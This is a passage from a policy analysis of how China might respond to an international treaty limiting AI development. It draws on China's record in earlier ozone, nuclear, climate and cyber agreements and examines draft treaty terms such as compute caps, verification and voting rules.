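Many people would reject Chinese rules as a model for a treaty because the rules serve a political purpose. Sheehan and Singer, who take Beijing's concern about losing control of AI seriously, also note the Party's unwavering focus on controlling information. No democratic government could sign a treaty that required its companies to keep their models' output politically acceptable to the state, and few would want to be seen praising a system that does this.

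A treaty could adopt China's procedures without its content rules. It could require each government to keep a register of advanced models, see test results before release and have access to run its own tests. The treaty would list a few tests that everyone must run, perhaps for hacking and biological weapons. Beijing could keep testing for political content under its own law without Washington having to do the same. This would suit China's diplomats, who want countries to respect one another's systems. The CAC's initiative on governing AI agents, published in July 2026, has a section on respecting diverse models of governance, as Johanna Costigan noted in DigiChina's *Forum*.

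The proposal to leave out political content is sensible, but it weakens part of the original argument. If companies spend most of their testing effort on political content, leaving it out removes most of what they now do. The offices, forms and accounts that remain would make new tests cheaper to introduce in China than in a country starting from nothing. But the tests would still be new, and Chinese companies would have to pay to run them and risk failing.

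### Training and open weights

Separating procedure from content does not help with a limit on training, because no Chinese rule resembles Scher and colleagues' ceiling. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, writing in the same DigiChina forum, observed that China emphasises the safety of applications and puts only modest requirements on the underlying models. The Interim Measures do set standards for training data, but they apply when a company offers a service to the public, and none of their duties increases with the amount of compute the company uses.

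Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models for anyone to download, and about 70% of the derivative models on Hugging Face now build on Chinese ones, according to Trivium China. After publication, nobody can correct a model everywhere or stop users from removing its safeguards. TC260 acknowledges these weaknesses in its framework, which also criticizes closed models for being hard for outsiders to audit. Testing before release matters more for an open model than for a closed one because it is the last chance to stop a dangerous model. But a rule that let a government block publication would threaten a practice that brings Chinese companies customers and Beijing goodwill.

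Webster, who edits DigiChina, thinks Beijing has not yet decided how to balance openness against security. He infers that officials have so far found the risks acceptable, because they could stop companies from publishing weights and have not. One reason he gives is that the state already monitors its internet closely enough not to fear dissidents using chatbots. Another is that China was vulnerable to American hackers before these models existed, and an attacker needs skill and computing power as well as a good model. Finally, because Chinese models trail American ones, Chinese officials can expect any unexpected harm to occur in the United States first and can hold back the next release if it does.

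The last reason could make a treaty harder to reach, because a country that expects its rival to run into trouble first has less reason to accept precautions early. China can let the Americans discover the dangers and suffer the consequences. This strategy works only while China stays behind, and only if the first accident is small enough to learn from, but a government might well find it attractive in the meantime.

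Beijing may be moving towards its own limits on open-weight models. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* reports that Beijing may introduce tiered rules to balance the models' risks. In October 2026 Concordia covered new Chinese export controls on AI in its newsletter, but did not expect them to end open release. Webster and Schaefer both think a serious incident could change Beijing's mind, and Webster adds that officials might respond with better safeguards instead of a ban. If China does begin to withhold the weights of its most dangerous models, a treaty could ask other countries to do the same, which would barely affect American companies that already keep their best models closed. Until then, such a clause would be a real concession by China, and its negotiators would want something from Washington in return.

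## How China behaved in earlier treaty negotiations

China has previously demanded something in return for accepting a burdensome international rule, and has sometimes got it. Its earlier negotiations are useful precedents because their terms varied widely. One treaty provided funding, another gave China a privileged status, and a third let it set its own target.

| Agreement | What it asked of China | What it offered China | What China did | What the United States did |
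|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol, as amended in 1990 | End the use of ozone-destroying chemicals | Money, technology and extra time | Joined in 1991 | Joined |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Not help others get nuclear weapons | The right to keep its own | Joined in 1992 | Joined |
| Test ban, 1996 | Stop nuclear test explosions | More protection from inspections | Signed, not ratified | Signed, not ratified |
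| Three-way nuclear talks | Negotiate over its arsenal | A seat beside the United States and Russia | Refuses | Proposes them |
| Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | No emissions target | Income from carbon credits | Ratified in 2002 | Signed, never ratified |
| Paris Agreement, 2015 | A target of its own choosing | Control over its own pace | Joined in 2016 | Joined in 2016, has left twice |
| UN cyber norms, 2015 | Voluntary restraint | The same restraint from rivals | Agreed | Agreed |

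### The ozone treaty and its fund

In 1987 governments agreed in Montreal to cut production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and halons, ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators and fire extinguishers. China sent observers to the talks but did not join the agreement. Zhao and Ortolano (2003), in *The Chinese Government’s Role in Implementing Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, traced China's decisions partly through interviews with officials.

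Tang Xiaoyan, a professor at Peking University, began studying ozone loss in 1984, and her research prompted the head of the State Science and Technology Commission to send observers to a UN working group two years later. The ministries then disagreed about joining the Montreal Protocol. The Ministry of Chemical Industry feared that imported substitutes would force newly opened factories to close, and the State Planning Commission thought the treaty would slow economic growth. The Ministry of Light Industry, which supervised refrigerator makers, wanted to join. The Protocol banned its members from trading CFCs and products containing them with non-members, so those companies would lose export markets if China stayed out.

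The ministries eventually agreed that China would not sign until the treaty guaranteed financial and technical aid for developing countries. Chinese delegates proposed an international fund in 1989. Working with India, they argued that rich countries had caused most of the damage and should pay most of the cost of ending it.

China's bargaining power came mainly from the ozone-depleting chemicals it might produce and use in the future. According to the UN Environment Programme's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990), the treaty's members accounted for over 90% of the world's production and consumption of these chemicals. But the programme's head warned that two industrialising nations with over a third of the world's people, which can only have been China and India, were still outside the treaty.

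Governments created the fund in London in June 1990, with $160 million for the first three years and up to $80 million more as further countries joined. Britain offered at least $9million, rising to $15 million if other major consumers joined. The donors were openly offering money to get China and India to join. Developing countries also had until 2010 to stop using CFCs and halons, ten years longer than rich ones. China's delegate said he would recommend the amended text to his government, and China joined on 14 June 1991, according to UNEP.

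Seven developing countries and seven others sit on the committee that runs the fund. They try to reach consensus, and if they fail, a proposal needs two-thirds of the votes and a majority in each group. With all 14 voting, that means ten votes, including at least four from each group. The United States initially supplied a quarter of the money, $13.3 million a year, but had no veto of its own.

This arrangement divides power equally between two groups of countries, not among individual countries. UNEP's *Decision XXXVI/19* lists China and the United States as committee members for 2025. The next committee includes the United States but not China, according to Ecolex (2025), a database of environmental law. China therefore joined a treaty that could leave it without a vote on the fund for a year at a time. In a treaty with only two parties, the same rule would give each party a veto.

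The ozone case offers some support for the equal-seat argument, but more for side payments. The Chinese ministries had made money and technology conditions for joining, and Zhao and Ortolano call the fund a driving force behind ratification. Equal voting probably made the fund more attractive, since donors could not set all its conditions, but it arrived together with the money, so its separate effect can't be determined. The trade ban and China's wish to look responsible also help explain why it joined.

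China missed its own voluntary reduction goals for 1996 but met the Montreal Protocol's mandatory freeze on CFCs in 1999. By then, the treaty's Multilateral Fund had begun paying for phase-outs across whole industries in yearly instalments, which China could collect only if it met that year's target. An AI agreement could use the same method to address the problem of who moves first. Washington could ease its chip controls in stages, each conditional on China's compliance so far.

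Chinese officials also had reason to worry that the donors would stop paying. In December 1994 the fund was nearly $10 million short of what it needed for eligible projects. Some experts told Zhao and Ortolano that rich countries had slowed their contributions once developing countries had ratified. A Chinese negotiator could cite that experience as a reason to doubt American promises about chips.

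A later ozone agreement, the Kigali Amendment, began with a 2013 pledge by Barack Obama and Xi Jinping to work together to reduce hydrofluorocarbons, which had replaced CFCs but warm the climate. The United States had sought China's support for years, according to the Center for American Progress (2013), an American think tank. Governments adopted the amendment in 2016, and China accepted it in 2021. *The Kigali Amendment’s and China’s* (2018) attributes the amendment's universal support largely to separate schedules under which rich countries cut first. This is an encouraging precedent for starting with a bilateral deal, although Obama and Xi could build on a treaty that had already worked for two decades.

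### Equal status in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) lets the five countries that tested a nuclear bomb before 1967 keep nuclear weapons, and obliges its other members never to acquire them. China stayed out for the treaty's first 24 years, even though it had tested a bomb in 1964 and so qualified from the beginning. As a member, it would have had the same right as the United States to keep its arsenal, and inspectors would not have counted its warheads.

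During the Cold War, Beijing criticised the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and opposed the two superpowers' nuclear monopoly (Zhan 2022, *China and the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (1968-1992)*). Sha Zukang, who later led China's arms control negotiations, explained the objection in the Wilson Center's *Oral History Interview with Sha Zukang* (2016). He asked "Why should we join?" when other countries had written the treaty before Beijing entered the UN and China had no part in it.

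The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty gave China equal status on paper, but that meant little to a government that Washington did not recognise until 1979. China joined on 9 March 1992, according to the US State Department's *Accession by France to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1992). The treaty's text had not changed, but the Cold War had ended and China had diplomatic relations with practically every major power. France, which had also stayed out, joined five months later.

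The NPT only partly supports the two main arguments about AI. China got formal equality with the United States and gave up almost nothing, because the heaviest obligations fell on others. But it could have had the same terms in 1968, so they were not enough to bring it in. Sha's account suggests that China also wanted decent relations with the other parties and some part in writing the rules. China might therefore resist an AI treaty that Washington drafted alone, even if it offered equal terms.

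Sha also recalls the 1995 conference, where the parties had to decide how long to extend the NPT. He had worked for years with an American ambassador to make the treaty permanent, but just before the conference his government decided to support only 25 more years.

He says he persuaded it to change its mind. Many of the countries sponsoring a permanent extension were developing countries friendly to China, and he argued that opposing them would be politically wrong. He also warned that a fixed end date would encourage states to prepare bombs for the day the treaty lapsed. Finally, more than half of the parties were already sponsors, so the extension would pass whatever China did.

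Sha was speaking two decades later, and he gives himself the central role and gets the year of China's accession wrong. If his account is broadly right, though, a firm Chinese position can change within days, and China dislikes opposing a large group of developing countries. An AI treaty with broad support among those countries would be harder for China to reject than one proposed only by the United States and its allies.

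### Inspections and evidence in the test ban

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) bans all nuclear explosions. Governments negotiated it in Geneva from January 1994 to August 1996. *China and the CTBT Negotiations*, a report published by Stanford University, calls these the first important multilateral disarmament talks in which China took part from beginning to end. China therefore had influence over the text, which it had lacked with the NPT.

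Much of the argument was about evidence. The treaty set up an international network of 321 monitoring stations to detect explosions through the ground, sea and air. The United States also wanted countries to be allowed to use their own intelligence, such as satellite images and possibly intercepted communications, to justify an inspection. According to the Acronym Institute's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997), Sha objected that this would put most countries in "an extremely unequal position" because only a few could gather such intelligence. He and his allies also feared that it would make spying legitimate.

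China proposed adding satellites to the shared network so that every party would see the same images, but most governments did not want to pay for them. The United States called the right to use its own intelligence a "treaty breaker", because it worried that without this right the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies would tell the Senate that nobody could verify the treaty. The final text allows such evidence if a country obtained it in keeping with international law. China accepted this, but declared when it signed that it opposed abuse of verification rights, including through "espionage or human intelligence" (Dutch Treaty Database, *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*).

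China did better on the rules for starting an inspection. The Americans wanted inspectors to go in unless a majority of the treaty's 51-member council voted to stop them. China wanted no inspection unless two-thirds (34 members) voted for it. The chairman proposed a simple majority of 26. Sha put the treaty at risk by saying China could not sign on those terms, and in August 1996 the Americans agreed to 30. Washington had insisted that nobody reopen the text, and the higher threshold was the only substantive change anyone obtained after late June.

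China also demanded the right to conduct "peaceful" nuclear explosions, for example to extract minerals. Sha said that a populous developing country could not give up a potentially useful technology forever. He settled for a clause that lets a future conference consider the matter, but the parties would have to agree unanimously twice before any such explosion could take place. In practice, China gave up the demand. Chinese statements about an equal right to develop AI might therefore leave more room for compromise than they appear to.

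In these negotiations, China cared about having a seat on the council, which supports the equal-seat argument, but it also cared about who could start an inspection and who could see the evidence. Under an AI treaty, it would probably object if American intelligence alone could trigger an inspection of a Chinese data centre. It might more readily accept readings from equipment that both countries had installed and could check.

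The test ban also placed a real limit on China. By its own account, China has conducted the fewest tests of the five nuclear-weapon states, so the ban preserved the United States' lead in testing experience. China kept testing during the negotiations, announced a halt shortly before they ended, and says it has not tested since. American officials have questioned that claim in recent years. Still, China's signing of the ban is perhaps the best evidence that it will sometimes accept a limit while it is behind.

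Beijing may have accepted it because China already had the arsenal it needed. The Stanford report says China had established "an effective nuclear force for self-defense" and wanted a peaceful environment for economic growth. A former Chinese negotiator wrote in China Daily (2014) that the United States also "exerted great pressure" on China during the talks. A Chinese leader who thought second place in AI was no safer than last would have less reason to accept a similar freeze.

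China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty on the first day, 24 September 1996, but neither China nor the United States has ratified it. The ban takes effect only after 44 named countries have ratified. China had insisted that every country able to test must join first, including India, Israel and Pakistan, and India refused to sign. This condition protected China from being bound while India remained free to test, but it also let any one of the 44 countries prevent the ban from taking effect.

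An older statement from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said that the legislature was considering the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty and that China had told other governments it would not be the obstacle. China is probably waiting for the United States, whose Senate voted against ratification in 1999, but it still helps to pay for the treaty's verification system. The ministry's *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2026) reports that China has been the second-largest contributor since 2020 and has finished 10 of its 11 monitoring stations. An AI treaty could end up the same way, with China and the United States observing most of it while neither is fully bound.

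China has accepted more intrusive inspections elsewhere. China and the United States both ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997. The convention opens commercial chemical plants to routine inspection. If one member accuses another of cheating, inspectors can also go in unless three-quarters of the governing council votes to stop them, which is close to the procedure China rejected for nuclear tests. No member has ever requested an inspection of this second kind, so China has not had to admit inspectors on a rival's accusation. China may have minded the procedure less in this convention because chemical plants hold fewer military secrets than nuclear sites. Data centres that serve both companies and the armed forces may be more like nuclear sites in the secrets they hold.

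### Refusing three-way nuclear talks

Since 2019 China has refused Trump's proposal to negotiate nuclear reductions together with the United States and Russia. The issue became more urgent on 5 February 2026, when New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired without a replacement. That month Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning called the demand that China join such talks unfair and irrational, according to Infobae's *China ve "injusto e irracional" exigir a Pekín participar en las conversaciones* (2026). The ministry made much the same objection in its April report on the NPT, and Mao repeated the objection in October.

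Chinese officials justify their refusal to join disarmament talks by pointing to the gap in warhead numbers. UA.News' *China calls participation in disarmament talks unfair* cites Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates that in January 2026 China had about 620 warheads, the United States 5,042 and Russia 5,420. China says the United States and Russia should make deep, verifiable cuts first, and that all nuclear-weapon states should join multilateral talks when conditions are ripe. It has not said how deep those cuts would have to be.

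The Shenzhen summit in November 2026 did not change this position. Xi, Trump and Russian President Vladimir Putin declared that nobody could win a nuclear war and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Korea Times reported that they set no timetable and announced no reduction talks. Xi also called for all nuclear weapons to be banned and destroyed, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Face à Trump et Poutine, Xi Jinping réclame la destruction totale* (2026). Chinese leaders have made the same call since at least 1999. Xi risked almost nothing by repeating it, because neither Trump nor Putin was going to accept.

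Trump has offered China a place in nuclear arms talks with the United States and Russia, and China does not want it. Beijing evidently prefers staying out of the talks to joining as an equal, because it might have to accept limits while its arsenal is far smaller than theirs. This is the clearest evidence against the simple argument that China will join a treaty if it is offered an equal seat.

China's smaller arsenal explains why it would refuse to make the same cuts as the United States and Russia, but it is a weaker reason for refusing to talk at all. New START capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. If all three countries had adopted that ceiling, China could have more than doubled its arsenal before reaching it. China likely has two other motives. It may want to keep expanding its arsenal without agreeing to a limit, and it may fear inspections, because a small force is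 safer when a rival does not know where it is. China's foreign ministry warns in its NPT report that "inappropriate transparency" can undermine strategic stability.

China proposes a treaty in which nuclear powers promise not to use nuclear weapons first, rather than one that reduces arsenals. It has made this promise unilaterally since its first nuclear test in 1964, and it gave the other four powers a draft treaty in 1994. The proposal illustrates the codification argument, since it would write existing Chinese policy into a treaty and require the United States to change its own policy. Washington has not accepted it. The treaty would also be very hard to verify, because a country could sign it and keep every weapon it would need to strike first.

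Chinese negotiators could make the same argument about AI. They could say that the country with more chips must cut first, and offer a promise about how they will use AI instead of a limit on building it. The argument would be weaker if Chinese models caught up with American ones, but Beijing might then think it could win the race and prefer that to a treaty.

### Climate targets from Kyoto to Paris

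The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding limits on greenhouse gas emissions for rich countries only, so China did not have to cut anything when it ratified the treaty in 2002. China also received a side payment, because its companies earned money under the Protocol by selling credits for projects that reduced emissions.

These terms helped keep the United States out. In July 1997 the Senate voted 95–0 against any climate treaty that would bind rich countries without also binding developing ones. Zhao and Ortolano noted in 2003 that Washington had made Chinese participation a condition of joining any global climate agreement. An AI treaty that codified Chinese rules would risk a similar Senate vote.

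The 2015 Paris Agreement was the closest precedent for a treaty that codifies what states already plan to do. Every country sets its own emissions target, reports on its progress and submits a new target every five years. The duties to submit and report are binding, but no country breaks international law by missing its target. Leaving the targets non-binding also let Obama join without asking the Senate to approve a treaty.

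China's first pledge under the Paris Agreement was to peak its carbon dioxide emissions around 2030. Xi had announced this goal beside Obama in November 2014, a year before the Paris conference, and it broadly matched where Chinese energy policy was already heading. China therefore joined on terms it had set itself, much as the codification argument would predict. It also had other reasons to join, since smog had become a political problem in Chinese cities and Chinese companies stood to sell solar panels and batteries to countries that cut their emissions.

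The agreement still helped to make China's targets stricter over time. In 2020 Xi brought the target date for peak emissions forward to before 2030 and promised carbon neutrality by 2060. In 2025 he announced that China would cut its emissions to 7–10% below their peak by 2035. These commitments are modest for the world's largest emitter, and falling clean energy prices may explain them better than the treaty. But China stayed when the United States left in 2020 and again in January 2026. It is easier for a government to stay in a treaty that others leave when it sets its own targets and its companies profit from meeting them.

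China would probably join an AI agreement modelled on the Paris Agreement, in which each country registered its own limits on AI training and reported whether it had kept them. Such an agreement might help gather information. But if a single developer can cause a loss of control over AI, the danger depends largely on the most permissive national limit, and every country would be free to set a permissive one. Climate change is different because it depends on total emissions over decades, so cuts elsewhere can partly offset one country's weak target.

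### Rules for cyberspace

Rival states have agreed on voluntary norms for cyber security in UN talks where every participant had a veto. According to a column on AI governance in The Indian Express, a group of government experts first met in 2004 and spent a decade establishing that international law applies in cyberspace. In 2015 experts from 20 countries, including China, the United States and Russia, agreed on 11 norms, which the General Assembly endorsed. For example, states should not attack one another's critical infrastructure or knowingly let others use their territory for harmful cyber operations.

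The next round of talks failed in 2017 over self-defence and the laws of war. The General Assembly then created two competing groups, one sponsored by Russia and one backed by the United States. Both reaffirmed the 11 norms in 2021. A permanent UN body has since taken over the work, but it still cannot make rules that bind states.

In December 2015, months after the experts had agreed, hackers cut off electricity to over 200,000 people in Ukraine. The United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack. In 2024 American agencies said that Chinese state hackers had spent years inside the networks of American power, water and transport systems, apparently to be able to disrupt those systems in a war. China denies this. If the agencies are right, the norm did not stop China from preparing an attack, although China has not carried out one on the scale of the attack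 in Ukraine.

Obama and Xi also made a narrower promise in September 2015, that neither government would steal trade secrets online to help its companies. Security firms saw fewer Chinese intrusions afterwards, but the decline had begun a year earlier, and by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the promise. Washington had threatened sanctions just before Xi's visit, so fear of punishment may explain any improvement better than the promise does.

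The cyber norms give the codification argument very little support. Every government could endorse them because each could claim that it already followed them, and secrecy made that claim hard to disprove. Equal standing brought the rivals into the talks, but it also meant that each could veto the text, which kept it weak. The column is more hopeful, arguing that unenforced norms can still create habits of consultation and a common language. These could help the new AI incident channel.

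### How far the comparisons apply to AI

China made most of its burdensome treaty commitments between 1991 and 1997, when it joined the ozone and chemical weapons treaties and signed the test ban. Sha calls the 1990s a golden age of arms control, in which the superpowers were reducing their weapons. China was also much poorer then and eager to end its isolation. Now that it has the world's second-largest economy, it may value foreign money and approval less. It still sometimes accepts new limits, as it did with the Kigali Amendment in 2021, but that amendment gave it plenty of time to comply, and its companies had other gases to sell.

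AI also changes much faster than the technologies in these treaties. China had almost two decades to phase out CFCs, and the test ban is still not in force 30 years after its signing. A limit on the computing power used to train AI could become useless within months if developers learned to build the same model with less. Negotiators would need a way to update the limit quickly.

Under the ozone treaty, a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both developing and developed countries can tighten limits on chemicals the treaty already covers. The decision then binds every party without new ratifications. China therefore accepted that other countries could make its obligations stricter against its will. It might accept this again for AI if a large group of developing countries could protect its interests. It would be much less likely to do so if the United States and its allies had enough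 votes to tighten the rules on their own.

Private companies build frontier AI, whereas governments own nuclear warheads. The ozone treaty is therefore a better guide to an AI treaty than nuclear arms treaties are, because its negotiators also had to change what factories made. The treaty's fund could pay for new equipment, patents and retraining, and for plants that closed early or stood idle. An AI fund could in principle pay for idle data centres, but the sums would be far larger, and donor governments might not want to create such an obligation. In 1990 a major potential donor insisted that even the modest ozone fund should not set a precedent for other negotiations.

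Companies could also replace CFCs with something else and keep selling refrigerators. China was much less willing to commit where it lacked a good substitute. In 2003 it had not ratified several later amendments to the ozone treaty, mainly because of limits on methyl bromide, a pesticide its farmers used widely. The environmental agency wanted to ratify them, but the agriculture ministry and the state tobacco monopoly were opposed. AI companies have no safer substitute that would bring the same military and commercial advantages as training a more powerful model.

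Finally, the gap between the United States and China is smaller in AI than in nuclear weapons, and harder to measure. Everyone agrees that the United States has many more warheads, about eight times as many by the Stockholm institute's estimates. Estimates of its lead in AI range from about seven months to the two years that Trump suggests, and the size of the lead may depend on whether one compares models, chips or the use of AI in industry. A smaller gap makes equal limits easier for China to accept, because they would leave it less far behind. It also makes it easier for Chinese leaders to believe that they can overtake the United States if they refuse limits.

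## What draft treaties offer China

Neither Beijing nor Washington has published a draft treaty that would limit AI. Existing drafts come mostly from American and European researchers and campaigners, who have to guess what China would accept. They are still worth reading as offers, because specific terms are easier to evaluate than speeches. The more ambitious drafts give China about as much legal power as the United States, but do much less to help it catch up.

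### A council of two

Scher and colleagues wrote the most detailed draft. An Executive Council, with the United States and China as its first two members, would run the treaty. It would set policy and the budget and appoint the head of a technical body, and it could add members. Both countries would have to agree before the Council could act, and either could veto the technical body's decisions. This is very close to the arrangement described in the equal-seat argument.

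Other countries would get far less. They could suggest amendments and join some discussions by invitation, but the two Council members could rewrite the treaty for everyone. Chinese diplomats, who have spent three years demanding an equal say for all countries, would have to defend this arrangement to friendly governments.

The veto would also cover surprise inspections. If one country suspected another of hiding a data centre, the Council would have to approve an inspection by consensus, and the draft does not bar the accused member from voting. China could therefore block an inspection of its own territory. That is more protection than it won in the nuclear test ban treaty, under which 30 of 51 council members can approve an inspection. Beijing would probably like this clause. Washington would have the same protection but might well conclude that the treaty could not be verified.

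To make up for this, the draft lets the United States and China each run an independent verification effort. Both countries would receive everything the technical body learned. They could also use their own satellites, intercepted signals and cyber operations, and each would promise not to hide anything from the other's verification effort. China objected in the 1990s that letting countries use their own intelligence for verification favours the few with good intelligence services. Its services are far stronger now, so the objection may have lost some force.

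Routine monitoring would be very intrusive. Within 120 days, each country would have to place every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, about $500,000 worth in 2025, in declared facilities under continuous monitoring. Before training a medium-sized model, a company would have to show the technical body its code and data. On-site American and Chinese inspectors would then both have to approve the run in writing, so an official from either country could stop a company's project in the other.

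Foreign officials could also interview AI researchers, and governments would have to offer asylum to whistleblowers from other countries. The Chinese Communist Party punishes citizens for passing secrets abroad, so it would find the whistleblower clause especially hard to accept.

The draft's harshest clause would let a country sabotage another's data centres, or bomb them as a last resort, if it had credible evidence that the other was developing superintelligence. China's veto would not protect it from such an attack, because the Council would review the attack only afterwards. The other parties would promise not to retaliate if the attack was necessary and proportionate. China would have the same right against the United States, but might doubt that it could use it as safely.

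Taiwan is another difficulty, because it makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could declare itself bound by the treaty without joining, much as it accepts nuclear inspections under an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Beijing has tolerated that arrangement for decades. But chips give Taiwan far more bargaining power than its reactors do, and Beijing might see an inspection deal for its chip factories as a step towards recognition of Taiwan as a state.

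### What the limits would freeze

The training limit is low enough for a country with few chips to reach. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need about two years to reach their ceiling of 10^24 operations. At the same efficiency, 1,600 would need about a week. Any serious Chinese developer could therefore train the largest model the treaty allowed, and an American company with a hundred times as many chips would be held to the same limit.

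Under the draft, companies could keep running existing models, even those far above the ceiling, but could train them further with no more than 10^23 operations. The draft also restricts research into more efficient training methods, which Chinese companies would otherwise use to make up for their lack of chips. American companies would keep their better models and would not have to share them. The draft would mostly stop the American lead from growing, though Scher and colleagues list the loss of that lead among their plan's drawbacks.

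China would do better on chips. Sales of AI chips between members would normally go ahead, which would reverse current American policy and give Beijing much of what it has been asking for. But the technical body has to authorise each sale, and either Council member can veto its decisions, so Washington could apparently still stop a shipment.

Sales of chipmaking equipment get no presumption of approval. Both Council members would have to consent to each one, because a country might join, build factories with foreign tools and then leave. The draft also restricts research into better AI chips and "advancements in the fabrication" of them. It does not make clear whether a Chinese factory would break this rule by learning to do what Taiwanese factories already do. If so, China would remain dependent on foreign suppliers for as long as the treaty lasted, possibly decades.

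The draft would freeze the gap in models, could narrow the gap in chips, and would preserve much of the gap in chipmaking ability. Whether China would tolerate this depends partly on how large the gaps are when it signs.

The research group Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. Finke uses this average in his study of how an AI treaty should end. In April 2026, CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. The Decoder reported that Britain's AI Security Institute estimated a gap of four to seven months for open models, down from six to ten at the start of 2025.

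Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see), according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). The headline went too far, because Kimi K3 is weak at hacking. How weak is uncertain, since CAISI had to estimate it from a single benchmark with 41 tasks.

A freeze would make China's seven-month lag permanent. If Chinese companies were only that far behind, Beijing might value a freeze well above the 0.3 out of 2 assumed in the bargaining example. But the seven-month figure comes mostly from comparing released models, and a freeze would also preserve whatever American companies had built and not released. The date of signing would matter too, because Beijing would prefer to sign just after a strong Chinese release and Washington just before one.

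The gap in computing power is much larger. Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about three-quarters of the performance of the world's AI computing clusters in May 2025, and China had 15%. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China's share at around 11%, measured by the power its chips use, and assumes it will reach about 15% by 2031. The gap between individual companies can be larger still. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

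The gap in chips would still matter under a ban on large training runs, because a country with five times as many can run five times as many copies of a model. If AI systems do much of a country's research, office work and military planning, the number of copies could matter more than a few months' lead in model quality.

### Equal caps and proportional freezes

Suppose one state has 80 units of compute, another has 15, and the rest of the world has 5. The first two numbers are close to the American and Chinese shares. The table shows how the two states would be affected by six rules that a negotiator could describe as treating them equally.

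| Rule | State with 80 | State with 15 | Ratio afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze both at their present level | 80 | 15 | 5.3 to 1 |
| Cut both by half | 40 | 7.5 | 5.3 to 1 |
| Let both grow by 10% a year for five years | 129 | 24 | 5.3 to 1 |
| Let both add 5 units a year for five years | 105 | 40 | 2.6 to 1 |
| Cap both at 40 | 40 | Up to 40 | 1 to 1, if the smaller state can get 25 more |
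| Cap both at 15 | 15 | 15 | 1 to 1 |

The first three rules are proportional, so they preserve the larger state's advantage however strict they are. Equal growth rates widen the difference between the two states from 65 units to 105. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 used a proportional rule, limiting American, British and Japanese battleships in a ratio of about 5 to 5 to 3. Japan accepted, but came to resent its smaller share and gave notice that it was leaving. A ratio of 80 to 15 would be much harder for a great power to accept.

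Equal caps would instead be harder on the United States than on China. A cap of 40 would make the United States switch off half its chips while China kept building, and an American president seems unlikely to agree to that. A cap of 80 would be easier for Washington to accept because the United States would not have to switch off any chips at first, but it would also let China grow more than fivefold.

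However, permission to own chips would help China little if it couldn't get them. If the United States signed an equal cap of 80 and kept its export controls, China might stay near 15 for years, and the cap would work much like a freeze. China's negotiators would have to examine the export rules as closely as the cap.

Scher and colleagues avoid some of this by capping each training run rather than each country's total. With a limit of 10 units per run, the larger state could train eight models at once and the smaller state only one, but neither could train a bigger model than the other. This works only if the limit is low. At 30 units per run, the smaller state could not reach the limit, and the larger state could train models twice as large as any the smaller state could train.

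### Votes and vetoes

The value of an equal vote also depends on who the other members are. Finke assumes that China and the members of NATO would sign his treaty. With one vote each and majority rule, China would have one vote in 33. It would need a veto or friendly members, so a proposal that adds developing countries would suit it better than one that adds American allies. In WAICO, the organisation it founded in Shanghai, China accepted a single vote among 38 members, most of them friendly.

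Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), a self-described rough research note, compares the main voting rules. States join more readily when decisions need unanimity, because nobody can outvote them, but the organisation then struggles to make decisions. Majority voting is faster but deters states that expect to be outvoted. Powerful states favour votes weighted by money or some other measure of size. Security organisations are more likely than others to require unanimity, so the two vetoes in the MIRI draft are fairly conventional.

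Allocating votes by compute, the obvious measure for an AI treaty, would be bad for China. Out of 100 votes, the United States would have 80, China 15 and the rest of the world 5. The United States could win any simple majority alone. Even if a decision needed 85 votes, the threshold the International Monetary Fund uses for its most important changes, the United States could reach that with the rest of the world's 5 votes, so China would have a veto only if the threshold were higher.

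China accepts unequal votes in some international organizations. It belongs to ITER, an international project to build a fusion reactor, in which the European Union has about 45% of the votes and the other members have about 10% each. ITER also requires unanimity on the budget, new members and amendments, so China can block the decisions that matter most to it. At the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China launched and the United States has not joined, votes depend on contributions, and China contributes the most. The United States has conditions of its own, and Forethought attributes its absence from the International Seabed Authority, which governs deep-sea mining, to the lack of weighted votes.

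A mixed rule might work better than any of these. Decisions by the ozone treaty's fund need majorities of both developing and developed countries. An AI treaty could let a technical body make small changes by majority vote and give China and the United States vetoes over the training limits. But if developers found a way to train dangerous models with less compute, either country could use its veto to keep an outdated limit in place. Scher and colleagues partly address this by letting the head of the technical body tighten a limit immediately in an emergency. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

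### How easily China could leave

A government may accept a risky treaty if it can withdraw later. Finke expects countries to want that option more than usual in an AI treaty, because their views of the technology are likely to change quickly. He also thinks a country with no legal way to withdraw is more likely to cheat.

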